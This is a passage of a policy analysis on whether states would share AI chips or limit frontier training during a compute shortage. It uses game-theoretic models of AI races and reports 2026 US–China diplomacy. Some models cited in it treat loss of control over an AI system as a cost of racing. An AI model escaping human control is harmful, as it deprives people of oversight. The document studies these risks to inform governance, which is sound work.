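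The best argument for accepting a binding commitment is that it would make American chips a safer choice for allies. An ally that fears losing them in a shortage has more reason to buy Chinese chips or to pay for its own. CNAS warns of a repeat of 5G, the mobile network technology in which the United States did pioneering work but lost the world market to the Chinese company Huawei.

That benefit would arrive over years, while American companies would feel the loss of compute immediately. The United States would probably honour small loans to allies, which would do it little harm. It seems much less likely to let a leading American developer go short for several months so that a European or Japanese competitor could keep working.

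### Consumer states on their own

A group without the United States would have better incentives to keep its commitments, but far less compute. Its members would be more equal, so each could expect to give in one shortage and receive in another. Few of them see each other as military rivals, which keeps λ low.

Suppose five members have 100,000 chips each and one of them loses a fifth of its chips. The other four can lend it 4,000 each, which leaves all five 4 per cent short. If all five lose a fifth at once, none will have chips to spare.

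A shortage is more likely to hit every member than just one, because they all depend on the same suppliers. An accident at TSMC or a general American export ban would affect them all. Sharing would work best after a local accident or a ban aimed at a single country. As with oil, a promise of help might also discourage a supplier from singling out one member.

Members of a chip-sharing system might not control the chips on their own territory. American companies run many data centres abroad, and American export rules cover the chips inside them. If the United States cut off one member, it could also cut off a neighbour that lent that member computing time.

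Joint bargaining may therefore help these countries more than sharing. The Elcano Royal Institute argues that 27 separate industrial policies weaken the EU in talks with the United States. A group that included the countries that make memory and chipmaking machines could promise to keep delivering them in return for firm promises of chip deliveries. It would need to negotiate this before a shortage, since withholding memory and machines during one would reduce chip production for everybody.

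### The United States and China together

China is badly short of advanced chips, so it would usually be the one asking for help. It could offer rare earths in return, because it does almost 90 per cent of the world's rare-earth refining. When it imposed export controls on gallium and germanium in 2023, it also showed that it was prepared to use its hold on minerals to pressure other countries.

Concern about relative gains would probably prevent sharing anyway. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, the United States aims to keep China permanently behind in advanced chips, currently by six to 18 months. CNAS treats every chip sent to China as one that an American or allied company does not get. A λ close to 1 reasonably describes both positions.

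The American decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China is weak evidence against this. It shows that the two countries can trade chips, but shows little about whether either would give them up to help the other. The chips are sold at full commercial price, and Nvidia, which earns the revenue, has no reason as a company to subtract China's military gain from its profits.

Lending computing time instead of chips would not solve the problem. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slowdown in AI development. The essay also asked Washington to crack down on China's remote access to data centres in other countries, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Few in Washington are likely to support a treaty that grants this access if even an American who wants to cooperate with China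 on slowing AI down wants to end it.

### What would help members comply?

Governments that deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to keep their promises about chips, as they do with oil, but this reason weakens if they think AI will soon permanently change the balance of power. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, models two countries racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In each round, the countries choose a normal or a faster pace. Cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, because the steady returns from cooperating then matter more than a head start.

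The sharing model represents the same problem as a lower δ. If a government values help in a later shortage only half as much as a benefit today, sharing is worthwhile at λ = 0 only if p is at least 0.67, and at λ = 0.5 it is never worthwhile. Governments that expect dramatic progress in AI within a few years may behave as if the present shortage were the last one that mattered.

Remote lending partly solves this problem. A lender can give computing time week by week and stop if the borrower breaks the rules, so the lender never has much at stake. Members could also return favours within months instead of waiting for another crisis, which would bring δ closer to 1. But a borrower can't plan a long project around computing time that the lender may withdraw next week.

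A cut would be easier to arrange because there are few chipmakers and few large buyers, but large companies can also refuse more effectively than millions of drivers. The Elcano Royal Institute thinks the White House increasingly has to negotiate with technology companies that no longer do as they are told.

### What would tempt them to defect?

The strongest temptation to break such commitments is the value of compute. CNAS quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in February 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI would earn four times as much revenue if they had twice as much compute. If the same relationship held for cuts, a company that gave up 10 per cent of its compute would lose 19 per cent of its revenue. Huang sells chips and so has reason to exaggerate, but even a 10 per cent loss would be a lot to ask of a company racing its competitors.

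Besides compensating companies, governments could limit how borrowers used the borrowed computing time. A loan that keeps a hospital's software running gives the borrower no military advantage, so even a suspicious lender might agree to it. Lenders could also cap the number of chips any one borrower used together, which is easier to check than the purpose of each program.

A borrower knows at once if the promised computing time fails to arrive, so secrecy is less of a threat to lending than it may seem, although the borrower may not know whether the lender's chips were really busy. Restraint in developing AI is much harder to observe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI, and finds that restraint is harder to sustain when each can hide its latest progress for a time. A longer delay lets a cheater build a bigger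 lead before its rival responds.

If companies reported to chip registers every 90 days, one of the proposed intervals, a company with 100,000 recent chips could finish a very large training run between two reports. Monthly figures from suppliers and regular visits to the biggest data centres would shorten the time between checks, though companies would object to the intrusion.

Politicians would also face pressure at home. When American diesel prices reached a record in 2026, the president threatened to keep the fuel in the country. A chip shortage is less visible to most voters, but they would notice if an AI service they paid for became slower while the government lent computing time abroad. Researchers might object first, since CNAS reports that high prices already threaten to shut them out. Members could protect some domestic users, such as hospitals and universities, from any cut, but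 other users would then have to give up more.

Companies would also cite their contracts. They have already had to accept fewer chips than they wanted. CNAS reports that analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, apparently because packaging was short. A company in that position would fight an order to pass chips to a foreign customer. Lending computing time instead would not affect the chip contracts, but it would interrupt service to cloud customers. Unless some of those customers had agreed to interruptions in advance, a government that wanted to comply might still be in court when the shortage ended.

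### Would states hold back frontier training?

Unlike sharing chips, limiting frontier training doesn't have to strengthen a rival. Suppose two countries each give up one unit of training and neither passes its chips to the other. Each loses 1 but counts the other's loss as a gain of λ, so its net loss is 1 − λ, which is zero when λ = 1. Two bitter rivals might therefore accept equal limits on training even though they would never share chips. Each would still gain 1 by cheating, so neither would agree without a way to check that the other was complying.

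A shortage could make it less costly for companies to limit training. According to CNAS, companies that are short of compute choose between stricter limits for customers, higher prices, less research and smaller models. If a company postponed a training run, it could use the chips to serve customers at the high prices a shortage brings. It would lose this income if the agreement sent the chips abroad, so a government might accept a limit on training more readily if its companies could keep the chips for other work.

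A shortage also makes cheating more rewarding, because the cheater's lead lasts longer. A country that finds its rival has moved ahead can normally buy more chips and try to catch up, but it can't in a shortage.

The one-round version of the RAND model shows how this could turn cooperation into a race. The country that develops AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If either country speeds up, both bear a cost c from the added danger, such as losing control of the system or starting a war. If only one speeds up, the cautious country still has a chance x of being first, which is less than half. Speeding up alone therefore pays if:

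(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and c = 2.5, which are again invented numbers. If the cautious country has a 25 per cent chance of being first, racing alone is worth 2, less than the danger it creates, so both countries can sensibly hold back. If a shortage cuts that chance to 10 per cent, racing alone is worth 3.2, and each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Even when the chance is 25 per cent, each would race if it expected the other to, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise verification so strongly.

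Some researchers think the incentives are more favourable. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that the United States should prefer mutual restraint, provided it can trust its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give each country a score of 5 if neither races. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0, so a country that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat. But these scores assume that the winner of a race would face great danger, which many governments doubt.

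Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show how much depends on that belief. In their model, a country that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. They measure the damage from losing control against the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1. Their formulas give the following thresholds if the winner takes everything and both countries are fairly sure what it takes to win:

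| Situation | Damage needed for a country to pause if its rival also pauses | Damage needed for it to pause even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal countries | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader with an 88 per cent chance of winning | 0 | 1.4 |
| Its weaker rival | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Two evenly matched countries that put the damage at 3 would both pause if they trusted each other, and would both race otherwise. A country that is well ahead would pause at that level of damage whatever its rival did, and the rival would use the pause to catch up. In an agreement between the United States and China, the country with more to lose from a pause may therefore be the easier one to persuade. The model has only one round, so the leader cannot resume racing in response, as a real government would.

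Fudenberg and Koh do allow the two sides to respond. In their model, the companies race if the danger is low and hold back if it is high. In between, either outcome is stable, so the result depends on the companies' expectations. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

None of these models is about a chip shortage. They explain why a country might slow down to avoid a disaster, and a 90-day limit meant to free chips would reduce that danger only slightly. The limit would also require much less of countries than a lasting moratorium would.

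The American and Chinese governments both took discouraging public positions in September 2026. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump played down calls to slow AI development and said "whoever wins AI, wins", as Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. China's foreign ministry answered the essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

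The essay also asked the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, so Beijing was rejecting a slowdown that would have left it behind. That makes its reaction weaker evidence that it would reject limits on more equal terms. Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for governing AI, so such limits may be possible.

At their summit in Washington later that month, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count. In November, after a meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should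 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These smaller steps may build some trust, but none of them limits either country's chips or training.

American companies have been more open to a slowdown than their government. Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of several leading AI companies supported Amodei's call. Supporting a slowdown is easier while no agreement exists, and each company would still want proof that its competitors were slowing down too.

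Consumer states other than the United States could accept a training limit most easily because few of them have companies that train frontier models, but for the same reason their limit would free hardly any chips. If the United States and its allies agreed to a limit, it would free many more, but China could keep training. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If that were still true, a complete 90-day pause would erase half of the American lead. Limiting only the very largest runs would give up less of it, but an American president would still have to explain why the country had given up any of its lead to help allies through a shortage.

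A limit that also covered China would avoid that objection, since both countries would slow down together. It would need inspections that neither has accepted, and these would have to be in place before the shortage began. During a shortage, a government that suspected its rival of training in secret would have little reason to wait for proof, because chips would be too scarce for it to catch up later.
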